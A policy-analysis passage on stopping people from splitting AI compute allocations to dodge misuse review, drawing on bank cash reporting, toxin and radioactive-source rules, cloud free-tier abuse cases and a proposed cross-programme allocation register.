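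FinCEN estimates that a report takes about eight minutes to file, and its figures imply a cost of about $3.40 per report, or $71 million a year. Some bankers agreed with the estimate, but others told GAO that a report costs them between $10 and $81, mainly because managers and compliance staff check it by hand. If those figures applied to every report, the annual cost would be between $209 million and $1.7 billion.

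Investigators open few of these reports. Of the 167 million filed from 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies had opened 5.4% through FinCEN's website by the end of 2023. Some agencies also download the data to their own systems. Counting those systems too, GAO found that agencies opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023 alone. These counts are imprecise because investigators can see some details in search results without opening a report, and can download thousands of reports without reading any.

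About 91% of the agencies that GAO surveyed considered cash reports important to investigations or prosecutions, even though investigators use few of them. Investigators mostly search the reports for people they already suspect, so a large collection is useful even if they never open most of it. But about 64% of agencies thought they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports instead. The tax agency's criminal investigators, who keep better records than most, traced about 35 cases a year to a cash report.

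Investigators also value the limit because criminals rearrange their cash to avoid it, which can make them easier to notice. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of suspected structuring each year from 2019 to 2023, and investigators opened structuring reports through FinCEN's website more than 450,000 times a year from 2019 to 2022. A compute threshold could help in the same way, but only if someone looked for split requests from teams trying to avoid review.

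The records also suggest that the type of business is a better guide than size to what investigators need. In 2023, agencies opened 3.4% of the reports for more than $50,000 and 2.2% of those for less. They opened nearly 10% of recent reports from money services businesses, compared with less than 3% of those from banks and credit unions. Opening a report doesn't prove it was useful, but the pattern fits the evidence on AI models, where the type of work seems to be a better guide to danger than the amount of computing.

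### Trouble with adding things up

Banks differ in how they follow the aggregation rule. They have to add up transactions both by the customer who owns the account and by the person who brings in the cash, who may be an employee or a courier. A bank can't know whether that person will return later that day with more cash, so some banks record the details of everyone who brings in cash. One starts at $500, and others wait until a single transaction exceeds $10,000.

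Adding too much together also causes problems. One large bank told GAO about reports that named more than 750 people or businesses. Investigators complained that such reports can combine unrelated transactions and make it harder to trace the money. A compute programme that added together every request from one university would have the same problem.

Banks may also exempt some low-risk customers, such as companies listed on a stock exchange, but large banks seldom do. Checking and documenting an exemption takes more time and carries more legal risk than filing reports. A compute programme that wanted to exempt trusted teams from a misuse review would have to make the exemption easier than the review, which would be difficult if the review took only half an hour.

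GAO recommended that FinCEN clarify the aggregation rule and reduce the number of unused reports. FinCEN agreed, but it was still studying both changes when it last updated GAO in 2025.

### Honest people who looked like criminals

Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa for decades and usually deposited less than $10,000 at a time. Her mother had told her that this would save the bank paperwork. In 2013, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized almost $33,000 from the restaurant's bank account without charging her with a crime. American law allows this because the government can take legal action against the money itself. Prosecutors dropped the case in December 2014, after newspapers reported on it.

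There were many similar cases. In 2017, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of IRS seizures for structuring and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Investigators liked these cases partly because they were quick. The deposits were already in the bank's records, and many owners settled to get some of their money back. The IRS restricted such seizures in 2014, and Congress wrote the restriction into law in 2019. The agency may now seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

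Bankers told GAO that customers who feel uneasy about giving personal details for a report sometimes cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. Splitting the transaction may be a crime, and the bank then has to report the customer as suspicious.

False alarms are likely whenever structuring is rare. Suppose 500 investigators each have several requests just below a limit, and five of them are trying to avoid a misuse review. If a test flags four of those five and a tenth of the other 495, it will flag about 54 people, 50 of whom are innocent. It would be reasonable to ask all 54 how their projects fit together, but suspending their accounts would be unfair and could keep a student from finishing a degree.

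### Small accounts with few questions

Some countries let people open a bank account without full identity documents if the account stays small. They do so because many poor people lack those documents and couldn't otherwise use a bank.

India's version, the "small account", dates from 2010. The customer needs only a photograph and a signature or thumbprint. The balance can't exceed 50,000 rupees (less than $600). Deposits can't exceed 100,000 rupees in a year, and withdrawals and transfers can't exceed 10,000 in a month. The account lasts a year, and the bank may extend it for another year if the customer has applied for an identity document. A branch can offer these accounts only if it can enforce the limits.

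Nigeria introduced three tiers of bank account in 2013. The lowest tier required very little identification but had the tightest limits on deposits and balances. In December 2023, the central bank ordered banks to link every personal account, including those in the lowest tier, to a national identity number or a bank verification number. The bank verification number is tied to the customer's fingerprints and is the same at every bank. A balance limit does little to restrict someone who can open 20 accounts, so linking accounts to a single number for each person makes the limit much more effective, even if the bank knows little else about the customer.

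The smallest tiers of compute programmes already have low limits, short applications and software that stops a project when its hours run out. But the programmes mostly lack a strong way to identify applicants. An email address is much weaker identification than a number tied to a fingerprint, and one person may have several addresses.

A cap also limits computing less effectively than it limits money. An Indian small account can never hold more than 50,000 rupees, however much has passed through it before, but a team that has used up its GPU-hours still has the model it trained and can continue training it with the next allocation.

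### Toxins and radioactive material

Like compute tiers, American rules on dangerous toxins set a limit for each principal investigator. A laboratory that works with certain toxins, such as ricin or botulinum toxin, must register with the government, and its staff must pass a security check. An investigator who never holds more than the limit for a toxin is exempt. The limits vary with potency, and the lowest are thousands of times smaller than the highest.

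This approach suits researchers who need tiny samples, but ten investigators in one building can each hold the exempt amount without any of them registering. Someone might also build up a stock from several small orders. In 2012, the government therefore began requiring suppliers to make sure that a recipient has a legitimate need for the toxin before sending even an exempt amount, and to record the recipient and the amount. Suppliers must also report suspicious activity.

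This comes close to a minimal misuse review for small requests. A compute programme could ask every applicant with a sensitive project to explain its purpose in a sentence or two, and keep the answers where staff could search them. The toxin limit is harder to apply to computing because it covers only what an investigator holds at any one time. Toxin used up in an experiment is gone and no longer counts toward the limit, but a model trained with last year's computing may still exist.

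The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faces a harder version of the problem, since many hospitals and companies have good reasons to buy radioactive sources. It sorts the sources into categories by how much harm they could do. The strictest security rules apply to the top two categories, for which sellers must confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator. The rules for the third category are lighter, although several category 3 sources together can be as dangerous as one from category 2.

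The NRC has a useful way to add unlike materials. It divides the amount of each material by the limit for that material, and then adds the results:

Total = (amount of A ÷ limit for A) + (amount of B ÷ limit for B) + …

If the total is 1 or more, the stricter rules apply. The same sum would work for allocations on different chips. A training run needs about 70,000 hours on H100-class chips, or 220,000 on A100-class chips, to reach 10²³ FLOP. A team with 40,000 H100-hours and 110,000 A100-hours is below both figures, but it has 0.57 of the first and 0.50 of the second. The total is 1.07, so together the two allocations could pass the 10²³ FLOP threshold.

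The NRC applies this sum to material that is stored together, so the rule doesn't catch separate purchases before they arrive. Undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office showed this weakness in a test reported in 2016. They set up fake companies and applied for three licences. Regulators refused the first two after looking more closely at the companies, but granted the third. The investigators then got two sellers to agree to supply amounts that each fell in the third category but together reached the second. They never took delivery. In another test, reported in 2022, sellers shipped third-category material to fake companies with forged licences, and the investigators refused it on arrival.

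The NRC had already tightened its checks on unknown applicants after a similar test in 2007. In 2024, it proposed that sellers should have to confirm licences with the regulator for third-category amounts too. In the 2016 test, each seller received an order of an acceptable size from a customer who appeared to have a licence. Neither seller could have discovered the other order by examining its own more carefully. Similarly, unless compute programmes share information, they cannot discover that a team also has time elsewhere by examining its request more carefully.

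The test's two refusals came from regulators who looked beyond the paperwork and checked whether there was a real business behind the application. An allocation office could similarly call the department that an unfamiliar applicant claims to belong to.

### Public purchases just below a limit

Governments usually require open competition for large purchases and allow simpler procedures for small ones, so officials have a reason to keep a contract small. Economists have looked for clusters of contracts just below the size limits for the simpler procedures.

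In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (2017), Palguta and Pertold studied a 2006 Czech reform that let officials choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values. An unusual number of contracts soon appeared just under those values, and these were more likely to go to firms with anonymous owners. Favouritism or corruption is therefore a plausible explanation, although the study couldn't prove it in any single case.

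A similar cluster in the United States seems to have a more innocent explanation. In *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (2021), Carril found many federal contracts just below an amount that triggers extra rules. But Carril estimated that the rules prevented little waste compared with the cost of following them, and that the best limit would be substantially higher. Some officials who kept contracts small were probably just avoiding pointless work.

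Both studies show that people respond to a limit. The Czech study reveals more about their motives because it also covers who won the contracts.

Purchasing law also restricts splitting. American federal rules forbid officials to break up a purchase merely to use a simpler procedure, so the test is purpose, as it is for cash. The European Union's rule depends on effect rather than motive. A public body may not divide a purchase if the effect is to escape the procurement rules, unless it has objective reasons. It must also add up the value of regular or renewable contracts of the same kind over 12 months.

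The European test would suit an allocation office better than the law on cash, because nobody would have to decide whether a team had meant to avoid a review. An investigator with three research grants has an objective reason for three projects, while seven applications for parts of one training run would be much harder to justify. The 12-month rule would also cover renewals, though a model that took several years to train would need a longer period.

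### What a compute programme could borrow

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposed customer checks for cloud companies, with a threshold set in total operations because providers already bill by chip-hour and can convert the hours. The paper also called for regular updates to the threshold and for cooperation among providers to make evasion harder. American bank reporting has gone more than 50 years without regular updates to its threshold, and the results support making them.

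The comparison with banks has limits, because banks deal in one standard unit and confirm their customers' identities. But banks rely on amounts partly because they know little about what the money is for. An allocation office receives a description of the work before it grants anything, can ask questions about it, and has far fewer cases to review. ACCESS received 1,167 requests in its first year, about as many as the cash reports financial institutions file every half hour.

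| Feature | Where it comes from | Does it transfer to compute? |
|---|---|---|
| One standard unit | Cash | Only after converting hours on different chips |
| Adding amounts as shares of their limits | Radioactive material | Yes, with each type of chip as a separate material |
| Confirmed identity | Banking | Partly; most programmes would need stronger checks than an email address |
| Adding one person's transactions in a day | Cash | Yes, but over months or years, and by project as well as by person |
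| Routine reports that accuse nobody | Cash | Yes, if someone uses them |
| Reports of suspicious behaviour below the limit | Cash | Yes, and a written proposal gives staff more to go on |
| Punishing people for splitting on purpose | Cash | Poorly; an office can rarely prove purpose, and most splitting is probably innocent |
| Judging a split by its effect, with exceptions for good reasons | EU purchasing | Yes |
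| Strict caps in place of full identity checks | Small bank accounts | Partly; software enforces the cap, but a team can keep its model and train it further |
| A limit on what each investigator holds | Toxins | Poorly; past computing still counts if it went into a model |
| A check of legitimate need for small amounts | Toxins | Yes, as a short question on the form |
| Confirming a buyer's licence with the regulator | Radioactive material | Only if programmes share records |
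| A limit that stays the same for decades | Cash | No; inflation makes a cash limit stricter, while faster chips make a GPU-hour limit looser |

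## What happened when free computing was open to people with many accounts?

Companies that gave free computing to anyone with an email address lost a lot of it to people who opened hundreds or thousands of accounts. Most of these people were mining cryptocurrency, which means running repetitive calculations in return for digital coins. Some providers began asking new users for payment cards, and others stopped offering free computing. Public compute programmes deal with universities and registered companies, which are harder to fake than an email account. But a fraud case in New York and a 2026 report from the AI company Anthropic are closer to their situation.

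### PurpleUrchin

In October 2022, the security company Sysdig exposed PurpleUrchin, one of the largest known campaigns to mine cryptocurrency on free computing accounts. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, counted more than 30 accounts on GitHub, where programmers store and test code, 2,000 on Heroku, which runs web applications, and 900 on a smaller testing service. Sysdig found the campaign after its scanning software flagged odd behaviour in a publicly shared program.

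A free GitHub account gave the miners only about 33 hours a month on a machine with two processor cores. Morin estimated that the group would need several thousand accounts to earn $137, and that a paying customer would have spent about $103,000 on the same computing, or roughly $750 for every dollar earned. GitHub's own costs were presumably lower than its prices, but the mining still made financial sense only because someone else paid for the computing.

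In January 2023, Unit 42, the research team of another security company, published *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, which raised the count to more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku, and traced the group's activity back to August 2019. Sysdig had found only a small part of the campaign, which was still growing. The group opened GitHub accounts fastest in November 2022, at three to five a minute, the month after Sysdig made the group's activities public.

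Some accounts left unpaid bills, but one of the largest Unit 42 found was only $190. A provider that investigated only its heaviest users or biggest debtors could easily have missed the whole campaign.

Heroku announced in August 2022 that it would end its free plans that November. It explained that its product, engineering and security teams were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse, but did not name PurpleUrchin. The change also affected legitimate users. More than 20,000 people with diabetes, or parents of children with diabetes, were using Heroku to run Nightscout, a program for monitoring blood glucose remotely, most of them on free plans. Heroku offered credits to selected open-source projects and promised a programme for students and non-profits.

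### Build services

Build services, also called CI runners, test a developer's code on the provider's machines whenever the code changes. They attract cryptocurrency miners because they have to run code that strangers send them. In *Robbery on DevOps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) found 1,974 instances of mining on 23 of these services between 2014 and 2021, with revenue of about $20,000 a month. The Record's *Crypto mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* listed ten affected providers, including GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft Azure, and reported that the mining slowed their normal operations.

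The problem grew as cryptocurrency prices rose. Chen's *Crypto miners are killing free CI* reports that GitLab restricted its free build service in September 2020 and Travis CI did the same two months later. In April 2021, Docker's build hours rose to twice their usual level (Docker, 2021). Docker had closed about 10,000 accounts for mining by the end of the month, but about 2,200 more miners appeared the following week. It withdrew free automated builds in June, but promised to keep supporting members of its open-source programme.

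GitLab kept its free service but began asking new users for a payment card in May 2021. It also made jobs fail once a user's free minutes had run out, and stopped blocked users' jobs (GitLab, 2021). Two months later it limited new public projects to 50,000 free minutes. GitLab expected these measures to make abuse more difficult and expensive, but not to end it.

Public AI computers have always had the most important of these controls, because their schedulers won't start a job that would exceed the project's allocation. A miner who won a Gateway award could waste 10,000 GPU-hours but could not run up a bill.

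### Charles Parks and the 10,000 students

Most abuse of free accounts takes a little computing from each one, but Charles O. Parks III also persuaded providers to raise his limits. Between January and August 2021, he defrauded two cloud companies of more than $3.5 million in computing and mined nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2025).

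Parks registered numerous accounts under different names and companies. He told one provider that he was building an online training business to serve 10,000 students at once, but neither the business nor the students existed. The providers noticed questionable usage and growing unpaid balances and asked him about them, but he deflected their questions. Prosecutors also said he structured his money transfers to avoid federal reporting rules. Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and in August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

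At $1.80 an hour, the H100 price used earlier, $3.5 million would buy about 1.9 million GPU-hours, more than the largest British award. The comparison is rough because Parks was using older machines at 2021 prices, but it suggests how much computing someone can get with a false story when nobody checks it. The providers had already noticed that something was wrong, which was the hard part. They would probably have lost much less if they had asked for evidence that the students existed, or refused him further computing until he paid.

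### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

Cloud companies often give credits to start-ups, but there is little public evidence on how often people obtain them dishonestly. The best recent evidence on start-up accounts concerns access to a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's outputs. The accounts had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. One reseller of access to AI models ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

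The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which would not look strange for a busy programmer. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts. The campaigns' prompts were repetitive and concentrated on a few valuable skills, such as coding, and some accounts shared payment methods and were active at the same times. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that version within 24 hours.

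This is Anthropic's own account, and the company uses it to argue for export controls it already supported. But its description of the weak points is useful. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people most often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Public compute programmes serve many of the same groups.

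The developers' motive also differed from the miners'. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers wanted something they were not allowed to buy, and saving money was at most a secondary aim. Someone trying to avoid a misuse review would be in a similar position.

### Cards, phones and shared details

A payment card is a convenient check because a bank has already identified its owner and most people have only a few. Google Cloud requires a card or another payment method for its free trial, to verify identity and reduce fraud. It may also ask customers in some countries to verify a bank account. But cards are far from a complete defence. Unit 42 concluded from PurpleUrchin's unpaid bills that the group had probably used fake or stolen ones.

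The check also excludes people without a card. In GitLab's forum discussion *Preventing Crypto Mining abuse on SaaS*, one user in Indonesia reported having no card, and employees objected that they couldn't use one for work. GitLab exempted paying customers and members of its education and open-source programmes, so the burden fell on newcomers nobody had vouched for.

GitLab now uses a risk score to decide how much evidence a new user must provide. Under *Identity verification*, every new user confirms an email address, medium-risk users also confirm a phone number, and high-risk users may have to provide a card as well. This resembles the size tiers of a compute programme, but the scrutiny depends on signs of risk in the account instead of the amount requested.

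Phone checks have gaps too. GitLab cannot do them in 15 countries and territories, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam, and they may fail in another 21. It advises people there to use a card or contact its support staff. A public programme open to researchers worldwide would have the same problem, though a national one would have less of it.

GitLab's ladder does not include a check of identity documents. Checking passports would make duplicate accounts much harder to open, but staff would have to store the copies securely, and some students have no passport. Universities have normally checked the identities of their employees and students already, so a programme could use university logins instead, as the EU Node does.

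Linking accounts by shared details burdens honest users the least, because they don't have to do anything. GitLab refuses phone numbers and cards associated with banned users, and Anthropic looks for shared payment methods. Such matches are weaker evidence that accounts belong to the same person at a university, where everyone may use the same network and one department may pay for several unrelated projects.

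### Starting quotas in the commercial cloud

Cloud companies also limit new customers with quotas, which cap the number of machines a customer can run at once. The starting quota for GPUs is often zero. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets default quotas for each region when a customer opens an account. It counts them in vCPUs, or virtual processors, even for machines that contain AI chips.

AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in the edition for its European Sovereign Cloud, lists default quotas of 5 vCPUs for standard machines and zero for Trn machines, which contain Amazon's own AI training chips. A guide from TU Delft ICT Innovation in the Netherlands shows an account with a quota of zero for AWS's G-type GPU machines. Google Cloud gives new accounts a single GPU quota that covers all regions, but its quota documentation does not state the number.

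| Provider and service | Starting limit | How a customer gets more |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, free trial | No GPUs | Switch to a paid account |
| Google Cloud, new paid account | One GPU limit for all regions; zero in at least one user's case | Ask; quotas may also rise with use |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud, standard machines | 5 vCPUs | Ask |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud, Trn machines | 0 | Ask |
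| AWS, G-type GPU machines, in TU Delft's example | 0 | Ask; usually takes less than one working day |

According to a reply on Amazon's community site, *In general how receptive is Amazon to service quotas increase requests*, AWS also approves small increases automatically but reviews large ones, may ask what the customer wants to do, and can refuse if the answer is unclear. Google may raise a customer's quotas as they use the service over time, so a record of ordinary use partly replaces an application.

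Requesting GPU quota can be frustrating for customers with modest needs. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a user who wanted one GPU for 50 to 100 hours a month to adapt a Korean speech model found that the request form accepted only numbers "between 0 and 0". In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, a customer called miend had paid Google for years but received automatic refusals. Google's sales staff couldn't help because the project was personal and did not belong to an organisation. Someone replied that the decision was mostly automated and based partly on undisclosed criteria. A public programme should give applicants a clearer explanation.

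Quotas limit how much a customer can use at once, but not the total over time. A customer who kept a quota of eight H100s busy for a year would use about 70,000 GPU-hours, enough to reach the EU's lower threshold, without ever asking for an increase. A grant of fixed hours controls the total better. Adding a quota to the grant would still be useful for a new team, because slow use gives staff time to notice a problem before most of the hours are gone.

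### What carries over to public programmes

Cryptocurrency mining is unusually well suited to tiny accounts, because thousands of small machines can each earn a little without exchanging data. Training a large model across thousands of such accounts would not work, so PurpleUrchin's numbers are a poor guide to how many duplicate applicants a public AI computer should expect.

Thousands of grant requests would also be easy to notice. At its peak, the group took four to six and a half hours to open as many GitHub accounts as ACCESS received requests in its first year. But someone with a hazardous project might need only two or three extra grants, and those requests would look much like the ones from legitimate applicants who split their work for ordinary reasons.

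The Parks case is the better warning for programmes that serve companies. Registering a company is cheap, and EuroHPC promises companies a decision within two to four working days through its quickest access modes. Staff could confirm that an unfamiliar company has employees and a product, or start it on a small allocation, before giving it 50,000 GPU-hours. University applicants are easier to check because the programme can contact a department that has no stake in the application.

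Providers' methods for detecting abuse carry over less well to public AI computers. Mining produces recognisable patterns, as did the attempts to copy Claude, but a harmful training run may look exactly like a harmless one in a programme's usage records.

Automated writing is likely to make public programmes more like open sign-up pages by making it easier to apply many times. Researchers used to spend hours or days on a proposal, which discouraged them from submitting many. Language models can now draft a plausible one-page proposal in minutes, including the calculations reviewers like to see. The same person could send slightly different versions to several programmes, or help colleagues submit them under their own names. Routes that choose partly at random, such as Gateway, are especially vulnerable because each extra application adds another chance of being selected.

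Programmes could rely less on the quality of the writing and more on facts that are hard to fake, such as a named university post or a funded research grant. Limiting applications per person would also help a lottery, if the programme knew who each person was. Docker, Heroku and GitLab all kept some support for open-source projects, students or educational users while restricting free access for everyone else. Anthropic later found that fraudsters favoured similar routes, so a programme can't assume that an affiliation listed on the form is real.

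## Could programmes and cloud providers share a register of allocations?

An allocation register is a shared record of who holds how much computing time across several programmes or providers. American public programmes could build one fairly easily, because several of them already keep their requests in the same database. Cloud companies would be harder to include, since they compete with each other and promise their customers confidentiality. In both cases, staff could use the register to see that the same people hold two awards, but they would still have to ask whether both awards support the same work.

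### What programmes already share

Anyone can look up an approved ACCESS project, but the full proposals and reviews are confidential. ACCESS shows them only to the project's leaders, reviewers without a conflict of interest, its own staff, the sites that run the machines, and NSF. Anyone else needs the principal investigator's permission.

ACCESS takes requests through the eXtensible Resource Allocation Service (XRAS), which it also runs for other organisations. ACCESS's *XRAS* lists seven clients, including the NAIRR pilot, the Texas Advanced Computing Center and the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR). *XRAS at 10 Years* (Hart, 2024) reports a core workload of about 500 requests a quarter and explains that a single database holds every client's records. The XRAS team set up the NAIRR pilot's version in about a week.

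Programmes can share a database without seeing each other's records. ACCESS's *XRAS Architecture Overview* describes how each client works in its own copy of the review and administration screens, and the submission system lets a client read and write only its own data. Some organisations that considered joining worried about who would see and control their data, so XRAS now has a standard service agreement. Staff in one programme therefore probably can't search another's awards, though the team that runs the database could presumably write a report that searches across programmes.

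In September 2026, NCAR (2026) invited its own staff to request shares of up to 250,000 GPU-hours through its XRAS page. If one of them received a share and also led an ACCESS project, both awards would be in the same database, but nothing would alert a reviewer that the same person held both. NSF officials and staff at a centre whose machines serve several programmes would be the most likely to notice, but they would have to remember the name.

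Two systems already cross programme boundaries. XDMoD tracks usage on NSF-supported machines, as Boerner and colleagues describe. ORCID, a non-profit, gives researchers a permanent identification number, and XRAS can add an award to a researcher's public ORCID profile, whichever client made the award. This comes close to a register, but the programme has to be an ORCID member and the researcher has to agree.

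Plans for closer links are modest. In 2024, Hart wanted XRAS to let a computing centre exchange allocation records with more than one group of programmes, which would require a review of the whole platform. According to Bruch, the new NAIRR operations center will build a single national portal on software from the Texas centre. Bruch's list of the center's tasks doesn't include exchanging award records with other programmes. XRAS can accept requests from portals that other organisations build, so the operations center could keep using the shared database.

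In Europe, a system called Puhuri manages access to machines that several organisations share, but it doesn't handle proposals or reviews. EuroHPC JU is also building a platform to give users one login across its supercomputers. A common login would make a register easier to build, because every centre would use the same identity for each user.

### Two proposals for cloud companies

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* proposes customer checks that start when a customer's total computing approaches a threshold. The provider would get warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. By the time the customer reached it, the provider would have to know the company's directors and owners, check them against government registries, and have a general description of the work. Otherwise, the provider would cut off the customer's access.

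Egan and Heim would make each provider responsible for noticing when one customer poses as several. They suggest that companies share information about customers who use several providers, and they see competition law as the main obstacle. American antitrust law restricts what competitors can tell each other, and a list of customers and the amounts they buy is commercially sensitive. But the US antitrust authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to cause problems. Egan and Heim want similar guidance for computing, or a law that protects companies that share information.

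In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose a wider role for providers. A provider would record who its customers are and how much computing they use, and it already collects most of this information for billing. It would normally give the government details only when the law required it, though very large training runs might require a report in advance.

They also recommend recording both how much computing a customer does and how fast. If a developer splits a model's training between two cloud providers, neither total may reach the threshold, but each provider would still see thousands of chips working at once. This could work even if the providers shared no information.

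Both proposals are meant for the largest models, and some of their reassuring arguments don't apply to public grants. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it, so warnings would rarely affect ordinary users. But with a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, a warning at 50% would come at about 35,000 H100-class hours, and a full Fast Lane grant would reach 71%. Heim and colleagues argue that if the threshold is slightly above the largest current models, a developer would have to spread a model ten times larger over more than ten providers to stay below it, and few companies have that much capacity. With a threshold of 10²³ FLOP, two medium-sized grants would be enough to exceed it. Public programmes therefore have a greater need to share records than the cloud companies discussed in these papers.

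American law provides little basis for a shared register. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those who train very large models. It had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order behind the reporting requirement. The identification requirement also rested on an order Trump signed in January 2021, which the revocation left in place. But the proposal covered only foreign customers, and as of December 2026 there still seems to be no general federal duty to identify American ones.

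### How banks compare notes

American banks, which already report large cash transactions to the government, have two ways to find out what other banks know.

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets banks tell each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. Both banks must register with FinCEN, keep the information secure and use it only for permitted purposes. If they do, the law protects them from being sued for sharing it. This is roughly the protection Egan and Heim want for cloud companies. However, taking part is voluntary, so a bank learns nothing about a customer's accounts at banks that haven't registered.

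Under section 314(a), FinCEN sends banks the names of people under investigation. The banks search their recent accounts and transactions and have two weeks to report any match. If they find none, they don't reply. The records stay with the banks, so nobody has to build a central database that thieves could attack.

An allocation office could copy the second method for the few applicants whose projects raise questions. It would ask other programmes, and any cloud companies that had agreed to take part, whether they were supplying the same person. This would be much easier to negotiate than a register. But the office would learn only about applicants it already had reason to ask about, and a two-week wait would be inconvenient for a programme that usually decides small requests in a day.

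### Do funders miss duplicates?

Research funders have a similar problem, because a scientist can win two grants for the same work. They commonly ask applicants to list their other funding, but some overlaps seem to get through. For *Same Work, Twice the Money?* (2013), Garner, McIver and Waitzkin used software to compare the summaries of several hundred thousand grants from five American funders, including NSF and the National Institutes of Health. They then read the most similar pairs and found 167 that looked like possible duplicates, involving about $70 million.

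They couldn't see the full applications, so some of the pairs may have been legitimate, such as awards for two stages of one project. The method would also miss duplicates with reworded summaries. The result is therefore only a rough guide to how often funders pay twice, but it is good evidence that separate agencies can overlook similar awards even when the summaries are public.

A programme could run the same kind of search on ACCESS and NAIRR abstracts now, without anyone's permission. It would work less well than it did in 2013, and be less reliable than matching people, because a language model can rewrite an abstract in seconds.

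### A minimal register

A register for misuse review needs only enough information to connect related awards and add them up. It can leave out proposals, reviews, code and data.

| Field | What the programme records | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Person | ORCID number and role of the project leader and each user | Finding people who appear in several projects |
| Organisation | ROR number, or a company registration number | Telling apart organisations with similar names |
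| Project | Project number, supporting grants, broad subject, any model it started from | Finding awards that support the same work |
| Machine | Name and type of chip | Converting hours |
| Hours | Awarded, used so far, and most GPUs used at once | Showing how much the team could train, and how fast |
| FLOP estimate | Hours converted at 40% utilisation | Adding up time on different chips |
| Dates | Start, end and any renewals | Keeping a running total over several years |

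ROR, the Research Organization Registry, is a public list of identification numbers for universities, laboratories and similar bodies. XRAS already uses ROR and ORCID numbers, and people can log in to the NAIRR pilot with ORCID, which the pilot chose as a neutral system for a multi-agency programme. But anyone with an email address can open an ORCID account, and one person could open two. A programme should accept an ORCID number only after the applicant has also logged in through a university or staff have checked the applicant's identity another way. Many small companies aren't in ROR, so a programme that serves them would also need company registration numbers.

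The programme also has to choose matching rules. If the rules are too loose, staff will get too many false matches, because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of projects. With 2,000 projects, about a year of requests at the XRAS rate, there are almost two million pairs. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 looked similar by chance, staff would have about 200 false matches to check.

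Three rules would keep the number manageable:

1. Two projects are linked if they have the same leader or supporting grant, if one started from the other's model, or if they share at least two researchers.
2. A similar name, abstract or employer never links two projects by itself.
3. Staff see a link only if the linked projects together exceed the threshold for misuse review and no single review has already covered them.

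The last rule does the most to limit workload, since most linked projects will be small. It also protects privacy, because nobody looks at a researcher's other awards without a reason.

Access to the register should be limited. Trained staff in each programme could check whether a new request has links to other awards that meet the rules, and would see only the linked awards. The register would log every search, and researchers could see and correct their own entries. Cloud companies that supplied records couldn't search the register, which would remove much of the competition problem because no company would learn about a rival's customers.

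Thieves or foreign intelligence services might still want the register, since it would show who is training large models in sensitive fields. For ACCESS projects, much of this is already public. The private information would be the lists of users, companies' plans and any notes on past matches. Programmes could limit the damage from a breach by keeping those notes in their own systems and deleting old entries, although a model may still exist after the record of its training is deleted.

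When staff find a match, they should ask both teams whether the projects contribute to the same model. If so, one review would cover the combined work. If not, staff would record the answer so that nobody has to ask again. A match alone shouldn't delay or cancel either award, since most people with two awards have done nothing wrong.

American programmes could start a trial with very little new software. XRAS lets administrators add questions to an application form, and ACCESS may release confidential information with the principal investigator's permission. Adding a question that asks for consent to compare awards would therefore meet both the technical and legal needs of a trial. Applicants with something to hide might refuse, so a permanent register would have to make consent a condition of receiving computing time.

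### One match and one false match

Suppose a biology professor receives 40,000 H100-hours from NAIRR to train a model on protein sequences. Four months later, a postdoctoral researcher in the same laboratory requests 35,000 hours on similar chips from ACCESS. The projects have different leaders and titles, and each is well below the 70,000 hours needed to reach 10²³ FLOP, the two programmes' threshold for reviewing biological models.

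The register matches the professor and two students to both projects and adds the awards of 40,000 and 35,000 hours, for a total of 75,000 hours, or about 1.07 × 10²³ FLOP. Staff ask whether the projects are connected, and the postdoc explains that the second award will continue training the professor's model on a larger set of sequences. The laboratory had run out of hours and applied where time was available, with no intention of avoiding a review. One misuse review now covers the whole model, and the reviewers ask what the team plans to release.

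The false match involves a software engineer who helps researchers at a large university run their programs. The engineer is a user on six projects of 30,000 hours each, in subjects from astronomy to linguistics. If the register linked any two projects that shared a person, it would treat all six as one body of work with 180,000 hours, more than twice the threshold, and staff would send questions to six professors.

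Requiring two shared researchers prevents this, unless the university assigns the same pair of engineers to every project. In that case, the programme can use the role field to leave support staff out of the matching. It would then miss a project whose real leader was listed as support staff, but that seems an acceptable trade-off for avoiding regular false alarms.

Usage records can't show whether two projects are training the same model. Heim and colleagues cite software that distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy using data on chip activity. But unrelated teams may well use the same type of model. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake could lead to a report to a regulator.

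### Matching on encrypted identifiers

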